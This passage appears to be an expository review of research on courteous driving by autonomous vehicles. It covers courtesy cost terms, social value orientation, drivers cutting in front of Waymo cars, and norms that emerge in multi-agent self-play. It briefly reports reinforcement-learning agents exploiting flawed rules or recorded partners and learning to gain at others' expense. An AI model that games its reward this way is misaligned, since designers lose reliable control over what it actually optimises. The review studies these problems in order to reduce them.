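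| What the car might have done | What the human would then have done | What the courteous car does |
|---|---|---|
| Not been there | Turned straight away | Slows and lets the human go |
| Done everything possible to help the human | Turned straight away | Slows and lets the human go |
| Carried on as before | Slowed down for the car | Goes first |

Letting the human turn first is generous, but a car going straight on would normally have priority here, and people behind it may not welcome the delay. The "carried on as before" baseline gives the more conventional result, but only because the car was already driving properly. A car that was already tailgating could continue without penalty. And because the car replans every tenth of a second, one that has started to cut in might count the rest of the manoeuvre as carrying on. None of the baselines accounts for right of way, though people often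 call a driver rude for ignoring it.

Two of the three baselines also make little difference to how the car behaves. One is the human's cost when the car does everything possible to help. No plan can make that cost lower, so the inconvenience is never negative and the "max" in the formula has no effect. The car then subtracts the same fixed number from every plan it compares, which cannot change the plan it chooses. It behaves exactly as if it had added λ times the human's whole cost to its own. The same usually holds when the baseline is an empty road. Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid adding the whole cost because a car penalized for costs it did not cause might be too conservative, but only their third baseline, "carried on as before", makes much difference.

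Being courteous to one driver can also mean being rude to another. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the automated car's lane, a human is coming the other way, and a third car is waiting behind. With a high enough λ, the automated car backs up to keep the third car from pulling out until the human has passed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be practical on a real road. They made the car courteous only to the human, and they leave open how it should divide its courtesy among several people.

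### Lane changes on Interstate 80

Sun and colleagues then asked whether human drivers behave as though they had a courtesy term. They took 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, from a public set of recordings called NGSIM, made by cameras on nearby buildings. They used 100 lane changes to fit two cost functions, one with only the selfish features and one with the courtesy term added. The fitting assumes that

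P(drive) ∝ exp(−C)

so that a drive with a lower cost is exponentially more likely, and it finds the weights that make the recorded drives as likely as possible.

A model with an extra term should fit the drives it was trained on at least as well as one without it, so the other 53 lane changes are the better test. On these, the paths planned with the courtesy term were closer on average to the ones people drove. They also left more room for the driver behind in the new lane. Sun and colleagues chart both results but do not give the size of the improvement as a number.

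This is reasonable evidence that a driver's effect on the car behind helps to predict how people change lanes, but weaker evidence that courtesy is the reason. Drivers who pull in just ahead of another car also risk being hit from behind, and the selfish model had only a simple safety feature based on the distance to surrounding cars. A better safety feature might have captured some of the same behaviour.

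The fitted weights also depend heavily on which features the researchers include, so they don't directly measure how much people care. When Sun and colleagues added the courtesy term, the weight on keeping to the speed limit fell from about 20,800 to 196, and the weight on avoiding sudden changes in acceleration rose from 580 to 67,000, even though the drivers and their lane changes were the same.

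The method also picks up drivers' bad habits, and Sun and colleagues doubt that an automated car should optimise a reward inferred from human driving. They suggest designers might set λ higher than the human value, especially when the car has no passengers, but the recordings cannot show how much higher.

### Leaving other people's plans alone

Two years later, some of the same researchers defined courtesy differently. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, no longer assumed that the other driver would react in the single best way. They gave each possible reaction a probability, which is higher for reactions that suit the other driver better. Courtesy then means changing these probabilities as little as possible:

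courtesy = exp(−D), D = Σ P₀ ln(P₀ / P₁)

The sum runs over the other driver's possible actions. P₀ is the probability of an action if the car were absent, and P₁ is its probability given the car's plan. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so a car that has no effect on the other driver scores 1. These invented cases illustrate the score.

| What the car does | Other driver's likely actions without the car | With the car | Courtesy |
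|---|---|---|---|
| Merges behind | 90% keep speed, 10% brake | 85% keep speed, 15% brake | 0.99 |
| Merges close ahead | 90% keep speed, 10% brake | 30% keep speed, 70% brake | 0.45 |
| Occupies one of two equally good lanes | 50% left lane, 50% right lane | 95% left lane, 5% right lane | 0.44 |

The last case scores slightly worse than cutting in, although the other driver loses almost nothing by taking the left lane. The 2018 version would penalize it very little. The 2020 version measures disturbance, which approximates harm well only when people strongly prefer what they were going to do.

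In simulated encounters at a roundabout, a car rewarded only for courtesy kept an average of 10.3 metres from the other car, compared with 8.7 metres for a purely selfish one. The encounters lasted 4.4 seconds instead of 4.6. The courteous car sped up to clear the way if it was ahead and yielded otherwise. Wang and colleagues also tested a preference for making the other driver's reaction easy to predict. This produced the worst driving of the three, with cars blocking or chasing others to limit the other driver's options, and the average distance fell to 5.7 metres.

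Wang and colleagues then estimated these preferences from 219 pairs of cars recorded at three roundabouts. At one American roundabout with stop signs, courtesy was the dominant motive 49 per cent of the time for drivers waiting to enter and 43 per cent of the time for drivers already inside, who had the right of way. The second figure is surprising, and the definition of courtesy may partly explain it. The model counts leaving the roundabout quickly as courtesy because it lets others in sooner, but a driver in a hurry would also leave quickly.

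The study also compared an American roundabout with a German one, both with yield signs. Courtesy was dominant for entering drivers 31 per cent of the time in the American case and 14 per cent in the German. Wang and colleagues attribute this to culture, but the comparison rests on 25 pairs of cars at one site and 26 at the other. The two American roundabouts differed by 18 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between the countries. Signs, layout and traffic evidently matter too, and the numbers are too small to separate their effects. The comparison does support caution about using a weight from one place in another. The Interstate 80 estimate, for example, comes from a single stretch of Californian motorway.

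When Wang and colleagues assumed that courtesy alone motivated every driver, the error in reproducing the recorded drives over one second was higher than with a purely selfish model, by 4 per cent for entering drivers and 11 per cent for those inside. Estimating each driver's own mix of motives reduced the error by 19 per cent for entering drivers and 3 per cent for those inside.

### Social value orientation

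Psychologists have their own measure of how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else, called social value orientation. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied it to driving. It expresses a driver's regard for another as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (other's reward)

At 0 degrees the driver is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45 degrees the driver is prosocial and counts both rewards equally, and at 90 degrees the driver is altruistic and counts only the other's. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss. Schwarting and colleagues cite studies in which about half of people are prosocial and about 40 per cent individualistic.

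In this example, a driver on a motorway sees another car nearing the end of the slip road. The rewards below are invented, and the last three columns give the driver's utility at each angle.

| Option | Own reward | Other's reward | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10 | 0 | **10** | 7.1 | 0 |
| Ease off | 8 | 7 | 8 | **10.6** | 7 |
| Brake hard | 2 | 9 | 2 | 7.8 | **9** |

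The egoistic driver holds their speed, the prosocial one eases off and the altruistic one brakes hard. The decision changes from holding speed to easing off at about 16 degrees, and to braking hard at about 72 degrees. Full altruism may not be the most courteous choice here, because braking hard for a small benefit to one person inconveniences everyone behind.

The angle is closely related to the courtesy term. At an angle φ, the other driver's reward has tan φ times the weight of the driver's own, so 45 degrees corresponds to λ = 1 when the courtesy term counts the other driver's whole cost. The angle also rewards doing someone a favour, which the courtesy term is designed not to do.

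Schwarting and colleagues estimate a driver's angle by predicting the driver's path at many candidate angles and seeing which predictions come closest to the real path. They model the encounter as a game and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver can do better by changing only their own plan. They infer the underlying rewards from NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101.

They tested the method on 92 merges and reported that it predicted people's paths with 25 per cent less error than a simple model in which every driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in lane.

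| Model | Error, relative to the simple model |
|---|---|
| Simple model, no interaction | 1.00 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each encounter | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle updated during the encounter | 0.753 |

Modelling the encounter as a game between egoistic drivers accounts for about 5 points of the improvement. Allowing for regard for others accounts for most of the rest, and the final error is about 20 per cent below that of the egoistic game. However, the model keeps updating the angle from a driver's recent movements, so the angle may improve predictions even if regard for others does not cause those movements.

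The estimates also change quickly. In one merge, the driver in the main lane gave no room at two seconds and appeared egoistic, then dropped back at five seconds and appeared more prosocial. Once the other car was in, the driver closed the gap and appeared egoistic again. Such quick changes are hard to reconcile with the kind of stable trait psychologists measure. *SocialTraj* (2025), which uses the angle to predict paths, assumes only that the angle stays consistent for a limited time. It may be safer to read the angle as a description of the driver's current behavior.

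The angle is also hard to infer from some behaviour. In the worked merge, every driver from −90 to 16 degrees would hold their speed, so an observer could not tell a spiteful driver from a mildly considerate one. Schwarting and colleagues found in simulation that the estimate was unreliable until the cars strongly affected each other. The approach also assumes that drivers are good at pursuing their own interests. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior* notes that game-theoretic models generally treat people as rational maximisers, but a driver who fails to leave a gap may not have looked.

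### Copying what people do

Merging drivers in the Highway 101 recordings were more competitive than the drivers they were merging in front of. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that an automated car could also become more competitive when it merges. They define socially compliant driving as behaving predictably, and they reason that other drivers expect a merging car to be somewhat assertive. They cite an analysis of automated-car crashes in California, which found that human drivers had rear-ended the automated car in 57 per cent of cases, often because it did something unexpected.

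Predictability is a benefit, but a predictable car can still be discourteous. A driver who has to brake for a merging car may resent it even if they expected it to push in. If designers copy the average angle, their cars' driving will also become part of the behaviour captured in later recordings. Schwarting and colleagues acknowledge that designers could instead simply give the car a prosocial angle. That choice concerns how cars ought to drive, so evidence about what kind of driving people prefer would inform it more directly than evidence about how people drive.

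Making every driver more considerate can have odd effects. For example, two altruists who reach a junction together may each wait for the other. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) studies simple two-player games in which each player gives some weight to the other's cost. It proves that as the weights change, the equilibrium can move a long way and in some cases grow without limit. As a rough illustration, suppose two drivers each move aside by 1 metre plus a fraction k of the distance the other moves. They settle at 1/(1 − k) metres, which is 2 metres when k is 0.5 and 10 metres when it is 0.9, and at k = 1 they never settle. The edges of a real road would limit this movement, but a designer who tests a courteous car only against selfish drivers would miss the effect.

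### Whose points are they?

Adding two drivers' rewards assumes that a point means the same for both. In the worked merge, suppose the designer had measured the other driver's reward in units five times as large, so that easing off gave that driver 1.4 points instead of 7. At 45 degrees, holding speed would then score 7.1 and easing off 6.6, so the supposedly prosocial driver would not make room, even though nothing about either person had changed. An angle of 45 degrees therefore has no fixed meaning until someone decides how to compare the two rewards.

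Inverse reinforcement learning infers each driver's reward from that driver's own choices. Those choices show how the driver trades time against comfort, but not whether a lost minute is worse for that driver than for another. The usual solution is to give every driver the same reward formula. This is fair in a sense, but it treats someone on the way to hospital like someone out for a Sunday drive.

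Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, raise a related objection. A driver usually can't tell what another driver is trying to achieve, so it is unrealistic to have one care about the other's whole reward. They also argue that a single angle confuses selfish drivers with reckless ones, who care little about anybody's safety, including their own. Their reward for driver i is

R = m · (cos φ · Vᵢ + sin φ · Vⱼ) + Gᵢ

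where Vᵢ and Vⱼ cover each driver's safety, comfort and rule-following, and Gᵢ is the driver's own goal, such as completing a lane change. The number m sets how much all the V terms matter compared with the goal, so a reckless driver has a low m and a selfish one has an angle near zero. Regard now extends only to things that a driver can see or guess. Tian and colleagues use this reward to generate varied traffic for testing automated cars, and the same change would make sense in a car's own reward.

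### Taking advantage of a courteous car

A car that reliably gives way encourages other drivers to push in. Suppose a driver who pushes in saves 5 seconds if the other car yields and loses 20 seconds if it doesn't. Pushing in then saves time on average only if the chance of the other car yielding is above 80 per cent. Human drivers may not yield that often, but a car known to give way reliably would.

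*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models this possibility as a leader–follower game in which the human leads and the cautious automated car follows. This reverses the roles in the situation that Sadigh and colleagues studied, since the human now predicts the car's reaction and uses it.

There is some evidence that people do this. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings published by the robotaxi company Waymo to compare 706 times a human driver cut in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 times one cut in front of another human driver.

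| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68% | 52% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9% | 14% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 52 km/h | 38 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The difference in gaps was still about 1.7 metres when Alhuraish and colleagues compared cases in which the car behind was travelling at similar speeds. They suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car they know won't contest the gap, or may have correctly judged that its braking is dependable and a shorter gap is safe enough. A field experiment they cite favours the first explanation.

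The study shows that people treat Waymo cars differently, and exploitation is a plausible but unproven reason. The cars that cut in front of a Waymo had a larger speed advantage, so they would tend to pull away faster and need less room to begin with. The shortest gaps were also rarer in front of Waymo cars, which is unexpected if drivers were pushing as hard as they could.

Courtesy terms can't be blamed for all of this. Any car that avoids collisions has to brake when somebody cuts in, even if its reward is entirely selfish, and the recordings don't show what Waymo's cars optimise. A designer could have a car give less weight to drivers who have just pushed in, much as people do, but the car would still have to let them in. Courtesy makes the most difference earlier, when the other driver is deciding whether to cut in.

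### Regard for others in multi-agent training

The studies by Sun, Wang and Schwarting put regard for others into planners. Recent work on multi-agent reinforcement learning trains each car partly on other drivers' rewards. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes research of this kind on merging, in which traffic became safer and smoother when designers chose suitable levels of altruism.

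The biggest change is that nobody has to infer the other driver's reward. Every car in the simulator has a known one, usually from the same formula, which also provides the common scale. In *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), each car receives

r = (1 − λ) · (own reward) + λ · (sum of the rewards of cars within range)

Because this adds up the neighbours' rewards, their combined weight grows with the number of neighbours. At λ = 0.5, one neighbour's reward counts as much as the car's own, and eight neighbours' rewards together count eight times as much.

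*COIN* (2026) instead gives each car a shared reward, the average of all active cars' individual rewards, alongside its own. A car's individual reward includes points for progress and speed, plus 10 for arriving and minus 5 for a collision or for leaving the road. Averaging keeps the shared reward from overwhelming the individual one, but it also shrinks the penalty for harming another car. If one car in a group of 20 crowds a neighbour off the road, the neighbour loses 5 points and the shared reward falls by only 0.25.

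Other recent studies have also examined Sun and colleagues' question of what difference a car's presence makes. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) adds each car's effect on the others to its reward, which is similar to using the baseline in which the car is absent. This helped cars choosing between a short route without priority and a slightly longer one with priority reach the best overall arrangement faster. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) combines this idea with the angle φ in a model of a congested bottleneck, where φ balances a car's own delay against the extra delay it causes everyone. Both studies concern traffic flow, where inconvenience is fairly easy to measure in seconds, but this measure would not penalize a frightening merge that delays nobody.

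*CARGO* (2026) instead uses responsibility to guide training for cooperative merging. Compared with the best competing method, it reduced crashes by 14 per cent in light traffic, 53 per cent in medium and 56 per cent in heavy. Yet only 31 per cent of attempts in heavy traffic ended in a successful merge, up from 19 per cent, and many of the rest ended without a crash or a merge. Avoiding harm to others is evidently not enough to merge into a busy lane, because some of the cars already there also have to make room.

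Training against a mixture of drivers can also teach a car to choose which drivers to merge in front of. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) trains a car to adjust quickly to neighbours with different reward weights. In one test, the car slowed to let two aggressive drivers past and then merged in front of a conservative one. This is sensible, and most people would do the same, but it means considerate drivers end up making most of the room.

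These rewards are simpler to optimise than the earlier ones, but they are less closely tied to human driving. In both *COIN* and the study with summed rewards, regard for others is a weight in a formula for simulated cars, and a weight that works well in simulation may not match what people expect on a real road. One way to restore the connection is to penalise a car for departing from recorded human driving while it trains against other agents. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes this as a remedy for self-play, which can otherwise settle on strategies no human would use. The car then learns people's courtesies without anyone having to define them, but it also learns their habit of pushing in when they merge.

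## Whether considerate driving emerges without a reward for it

A reward function may not need to put weight on other drivers' rewards if considerate driving already increases a car's own reward. Among many cars like itself, a car that forces its way into every gap will crash often, so it may learn to wait its turn without a reward for waiting. Several groups have tested this idea by training agents with rewards for little more than reaching a destination without a collision. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they studied different norms and tested the agents with different partners.

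### Which side to pass on

Two people walking towards each other in a corridor can pass on the left or on the right, and either works if both choose the same side. *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem with simulated robots. Each robot earned a reward for reaching its goal quickly and lost points for collisions and near misses. All the robots followed the same policy during training.

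The reward had no term for which side to pass on, yet two identical robots meeting head-on tended to pass on the right. Robots of different sizes and speeds tended to pass on the left. Another version of the policy kept right when meeting head-on but also overtook on the right, which mixes two human conventions. These habits depended largely on the neural network's starting values and the random encounters it trained on.

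Chen and colleagues added a penalty region around each robot to make the robots follow a human convention. Under the right-hand version, a robot loses points when an oncoming robot is one to four metres ahead and up to two metres to its right. It can avoid the penalty by moving right, so that the other robot passes on its left. Similar regions cover crossing and overtaking. The table shows the share of two-robot encounters that followed the right-hand convention.

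| Reward | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty region | 90% | 68% | 37% |
| Right-hand region | 98% | 85% | 83% |
| Left-hand region | 2% | 15% | 14% |

The penalty can be small because the two sides are otherwise almost equally good. If passing on either side takes the same time, a penalty equal to a hundredth of a second is enough to make one side better. If the robots start well to one side of each other, following the convention might take half a second longer, and a small penalty won't outweigh that, so the shares stay below 100 per cent. On average, the right-hand convention raised the time lost to avoiding the other robot from 0.27 to 0.31 seconds.

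The region's edges don't need to be precise either, because a robot that follows the convention stays well away from them. Chen and colleagues found that shrinking the region by 30 per cent lengthened training from 700 to 1,250 episodes but had little effect on the final behaviour, although regions that were too large could prevent training from converging. Sophy's rules for blame were a much harder case, because an agent could gain places by exploiting their mistakes, whereas a robot gains almost nothing by finding the exact edge of a passing region.

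A small penalty may still fail to change an established convention. Once everyone keeps left, a robot that switches sides alone risks a collision. Chen and colleagues found that some policies still passed on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes unless some of the recorded encounters were mirrored during training. They attribute this to random exploration rarely discovering how to pass on the other side.

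Chen and colleagues then ran the right-hand policy on a real robot moving at walking speed through a university building. About ten people a minute came within two metres of the robot, and the safety driver did not have to intervene in any of the ten runs. They say the robot generally respected the norms, but they did not run one without the penalty for comparison or report what the passers-by thought.

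### Road rules from crowding and poor sight

In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) looked for a wider range of conventions. Their simulated cars gained a point for reaching their destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road, with smaller penalties for jerky control and remaining distance. Both cars in a collision lost the same amount, regardless of who caused it.

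With perfect sensors, the cars drove aggressively and unlike people. When the researchers blanked out part of each car's view and put more cars on the road, the cars began to rely on lanes, traffic lights and safe distances. Cars with good sensing could sometimes cross safely on red, but those with poor sensing needed the signal to predict what others would do. However, training went badly when the sensors lost 75 per cent of their readings.

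The cars received the traffic light's state as a number, and nothing told them which value meant stop. Pal and colleagues had to watch each trained policy to find out which value its cars treated as red. As with the passing side, the cars needed a shared rule, but it did not matter which one. A car trained this way could therefore learn to stop on green, which would work among copies of itself but be dangerous on a real road.

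### Gigaflow

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play on a much larger scale, in a simulator built at Apple called Gigaflow. They trained a single policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, about 9,500 years of experience, without recordings of human drivers. Training took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Up to 150 cars, cyclists and pedestrians shared each simulated town, all controlled by the same policy.

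Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the reward minimalistic, but it has nine terms:

| Term | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 point |
| Collision | Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | 0 to 3 points, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Off-road | Leaving the road | 0 to 3 points |
| Comfort | Harsh acceleration or sudden changes in it | 0 to 0.1 for each limit exceeded |
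| Lane | Following the lane's direction and staying near its centre | Varies up to a hundredfold |
| Speed | Moving forward at more than 2.5 m/s | Small and fixed |
| Reversing | Driving backwards | Varies thirtyfold |
| Stop line | Crossing the line at a red light | 0 to 1 point |
| Time | Each step that passes while the car is moving | Tiny and fixed |

At the start of each episode, every agent drew its weights at random from these ranges. About a third of agents therefore had a basic collision penalty below one point, less than the value of reaching a goal. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Each agent had access to its own weights but not to those of other agents, so it could not rely on another car to give way.

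The researchers also made some drivers erratic. Up to 5 per cent occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent sometimes braked hard for no reason. This addresses the weakness Sophy developed through self-play because its copies never braked unexpectedly.

Gigaflow's policy did well on three sets of driving tests that it had not trained on. On nuPlan, which uses scenes from real cities, it scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2 for the best earlier system. It scored 99.2 on Waymax, where the best earlier score was at most 94.3, and also beat the specialist systems on three CARLA benchmarks. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, but the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In many of the others, two road users already overlapped at the start.

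In a separate test, the policy drove among copies of itself and went about three million kilometres between incidents. The researchers gave all the cars cautious weights for this test, including the maximum collision penalty, and made each car perceive the others as slightly larger than they were.

### How much was already in the reward

Much of Gigaflow's good conduct comes directly from the reward. The map supplies each lane's direction and the lane term discourages driving against it, so the agents never had to discover which side of the road to use. Stopping at red lights also has its own term. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the same trained policy ran red lights more readily when they lowered this term's weight, which is good evidence that the penalty was restraining it. The paper describes this term inconsistently, mentioning both stop signs and red lights in the main text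 but only red lights in the detailed definition.

Even the agents' patience came partly from the researchers' design choices. The time penalty stops when a car is stationary, which the researchers say makes agents more willing to wait at junctions. They also kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training, because an agent that discounts later rewards might otherwise gain by running them. The discount is mild, so a ten-second wait reduces the value of reaching a goal by only about 3 per cent. A reward takes about three and a half minutes to lose half its value, compared with 6.6 seconds for Sophy.

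Other behaviour had no reward term of its own, which makes it a better example of emergent cooperation. Agents learned to merge alternately from two lanes, get through junctions without lights and clear gridlock. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a motorway, and after about 90 million kilometres of training every car got through reliably. The collision penalty probably explains much of this cooperation, because a car that forces its way in among drivers with unknown priorities will often crash. But the researchers measured whether cars got through, so a merge in which timid drivers always waited for bold ones could score as well as one in which they took turns.

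Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also compared the Gigaflow policy with recorded traffic using Waymo's realism score, which measures how closely simulated speeds, distances and other features match those of real road users. Gigaflow scored 0.62, ahead of several systems trained on human data. The best system listed scored 0.66, and the recorded drives themselves scored 0.72. A policy that never moves scored 0.50, so Gigaflow covered only a little over half of the gap between that policy and the recordings. It matched human speeds particularly badly, scoring 0.26 on that component compared with 0.56 for the recordings.

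### Keeping self-play close to human driving

A designer can penalise the agent for departing from human behaviour instead of adding reward terms until the driving looks right. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a second network by self-play, giving it one point for reaching its goal and a penalty proportional to D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Wang and colleagues used to measure courtesy. Here D compares the car's own choices with a human's, and it is zero when the second network gives each action the same probability as the first does.

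If the imitating network waits at a junction 80 per cent of the time and goes the other 20 per cent, an agent that waits 5 per cent of the time has a D of about 1.9, while one that waits 70 per cent of the time has a D of 0.03. The penalty therefore favours waiting where people usually wait, without a written rule about junctions.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested the agents on 10,000 new scenes. When ordinary self-play agents drove among copies of themselves, 8.9 per cent collided. When a single agent drove among recordings of people instead, the rate rose to 27.3 per cent. The human penalty lowered these rates to 6.4 and 14.7 per cent. It also raised the share of agents that reached their goal among the recordings from 67 to 76 per cent, but slightly more of them left the road. Agents trained by imitation alone reached the goal only 44 per cent of the time.

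In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with far more simulated experience, about 63 years. They object that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms. Their own reward gives one point for reaching the goal and deducts one for a collision or for leaving the road. The last row of the table gives Waymo's realism score, and the other rows show how the agents drove among recorded people.

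| | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal safely | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Any collision | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Collision that was the agent's fault | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Realism | 0.680 | 0.725 |

Human data left the overall success rate almost unchanged. It reduced collisions, particularly those in which the agent was at fault under a standard formula, but more agents left the road. With only ten minutes of data, however, total collisions rose to 3.9 per cent. With enough data, the remaining crashes were also much milder. About 23 per cent of the ordinary agent's at-fault collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with 2 per cent for an agent trained with the human penalty.

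The agents' drives also took longer, averaging 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. Cornelisse and colleagues regard this as an improvement, because discounting makes an agent hurry even when a person would not. In their videos, the slower agents left larger gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions. This is the study's most direct evidence about considerate driving, but it comes from representative videos, and the researchers did not count how often either agent cut in.

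*SPACeR* (2025) also keeps self-play close to human driving, but it uses a large model of recorded traffic to reward human-like behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues compared their agents with a similarly large imitation system, trained on 52 days of driving. The imitation system had a higher realism score, 0.755, but caused more collisions and finished less of its route, so driving like people on average is evidently not enough to prevent collisions.

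None of these methods shows that considerate driving emerges by itself, because they all get the norm from recordings instead of reward terms.

### A pedestrian and a vehicle

The clearest evidence against relying on task rewards comes from *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026), which used a simple crossing game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle on paths that crossed, and both could change only their speed. Each started with 50 points and lost some for speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crossed first gained another 50. If they collided, the vehicle's final score was −100 and the pedestrian's was −150.

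The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and looked for what distinguished the games with high combined scores. They identified three principles:

- Predictability means that it becomes clear early on who will go first. The researchers measured it with a network that estimated the chance of each outcome from the players' recent movements.
- Value alignment means that one player claims priority while the other yields. In terms of social value orientation, the two players' angles should add up to about 90 degrees.
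- Awareness of advantage means that a player who is closer or faster usually goes first. The vehicle also goes first slightly more often, since it loses less in a collision.

Yang and colleagues then tested computer players against 24 new people, who each played 72 games without knowing that their opponent was a program. The computer players were small networks that copied the choices of a language model, which was too slow to play in real time. The networks were not trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers had prompted the language model in four ways, one of which explained the three principles. The table compares the player based on that prompt with the others.

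| Compared with | Its own score | Combined score of both players |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that only described the game | About 2.5 times as high | Nearly 4 times as high |
| Prompt to put avoiding collisions first | 11% higher | 12% higher |
| Prompt to infer the opponent's intention | 9% higher | 51% higher |
| Two people playing each other | 24% higher | 43% higher |

The fourfold improvement is over a very weak player. The principles added about 12 per cent over the prompt to avoid collisions, which is a stronger baseline. People also scored best when they played against the norm-based player, averaging 68 points.

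The combined score mostly measures safety and efficiency. The two players together get 150 points, minus penalties for changing speed, regardless of who crosses first, and they get −250 if they collide. One extra collision in every hundred games can therefore lower the average combined score by up to four points, while a player that always takes priority can have the same combined score as one that takes turns. The study also did not measure whether people found their opponent considerate.

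### Adding the principles to a reward

The comparison that bears most directly on reward design took place only in simulation. Yang and colleagues trained one agent on a task reward based on its own score, progress and risk of collision. They gave another agent the extra terms

0.01 · ΔW/100 − 0.01 · max(0, E − 5.27) − 0.02 · |S − 90|/90

ΔW is the change in the two players' combined expected score. E is the uncertainty about the outcome, summed over the game, and S is the sum of the players' social value orientation angles in degrees.

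By the end of training, the task-only agent's estimated probability of a collision was about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the norm-based agent. The norm-based agent's angles added up to about 90 degrees, while the task-only agent's stayed at 75, a sum that indicates both players were trying to go first. These measures somewhat favour the norm-based agent because its reward trained it on them directly.

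Yang and colleagues also ran a tournament between ten computer players, with 1,000 games for each pairing in each role. The norm-based agent had the highest individual and combined scores. The task-only agent scored fairly well for itself, but its combined scores were notably lower. It had learned to do well at its opponents' expense, which is what it was rewarded for. When it played the vehicle against the player whose prompt only described the game, neither side scored much above zero.

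This result is weaker evidence for the three principles than it first appears. The researchers also raised the norm-based agent's weight on collision risk from 0.015 to 0.030 and reduced its weight on progress from 0.035 to 0.025. Those changes alone would make it more careful. None of the extra terms directly represents awareness of advantage, and the term for the combined score is closer to ordinary regard for the other player. A comparison of only two agents cannot show which change mattered.

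The agents also trained for only 256,000 decisions. Cornelisse and colleagues used 20 billion simulated steps, about 80,000 times as many, and many of Gigaflow's skills appeared only late in training. The task-only agent might have improved with more training, but it could also have become better at pushing ahead of opponents who yield.

### When good manners pay

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of norm. Once most other agents pass on an agreed side, doing the same is in an agent's own interest, because it avoids a collision and gives up almost nothing. In the crossing game, however, only one player can get the 50 points for going first, so a player that yields gives them up.

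Suppose the vehicle can be sure of 50 points by yielding, and ignore the cost of changing speed. If it pushes ahead, it earns 100 points when the pedestrian yields and −100 when they collide. With q as the probability that the pedestrian yields, pushing ahead is better when

100q − 100(1 − q) > 50

or when q is above 75 per cent. The same calculation for the pedestrian gives 80 per cent. An agent trained only on its own score should therefore learn to push ahead of polite opponents and to yield to stubborn ones. Better training would make it more accurate about who will yield, and would not make it fairer.

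Gigaflow probably avoids some of this because its agents cannot tell who is willing to yield. Hidden weights and erratic drivers keep q uncertain, so waiting is often the better choice. But on a real road, a car may learn that people nearly always brake for it, and it could then lose the caution that depended on uncertainty.

Some norms combine both kinds of problem. When two copies of the same player met in the crossing game, they did much better if they considered who had the advantage. Without that information they had no way to decide who should go first, just as Chen and colleagues' robots needed a way to decide which side to use. Any rule that both players follow would prevent the collision, including one under which the vehicle always goes first. Neither self-play nor the combined score can show whether such a rule is fair to pedestrians.

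### Partners and measures

The agent's partners in a test also limit what the test can show about considerate driving. The next table shows what happens in each test when an agent crowds someone.

| Test partner | Used by | Reaction to crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | Chen, Pal and Cusumano-Towner and their colleagues | React as the agent would |
| Cars following a formula | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Usually brake to restore the gap |
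| Recordings of people | Cornelisse and colleagues | Carry on as recorded |
| People playing a game | Yang and colleagues | May yield, speed up or collide |

A car may be able to cut in front of a formula-driven car every time without consequence, but doing the same to a recorded car may cause a crash that a real driver would have prevented by braking. Recordings are also easy to exploit. Cornelisse and colleagues found that agents trained directly against recordings had a collision rate with them of only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but collided more often when driving among their own copies than agents trained by self-play with human data did.

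Most of the measures cover collisions, progress or resemblance to human driving, and none captures whether the other person objected. Measuring realism may even penalize considerate driving, because a car that leaves more room than people usually do will match the recordings less well. A more decisive experiment would train two agents whose rewards differ only in a courtesy term until neither improves, then have people drive among both and judge how each behaved.

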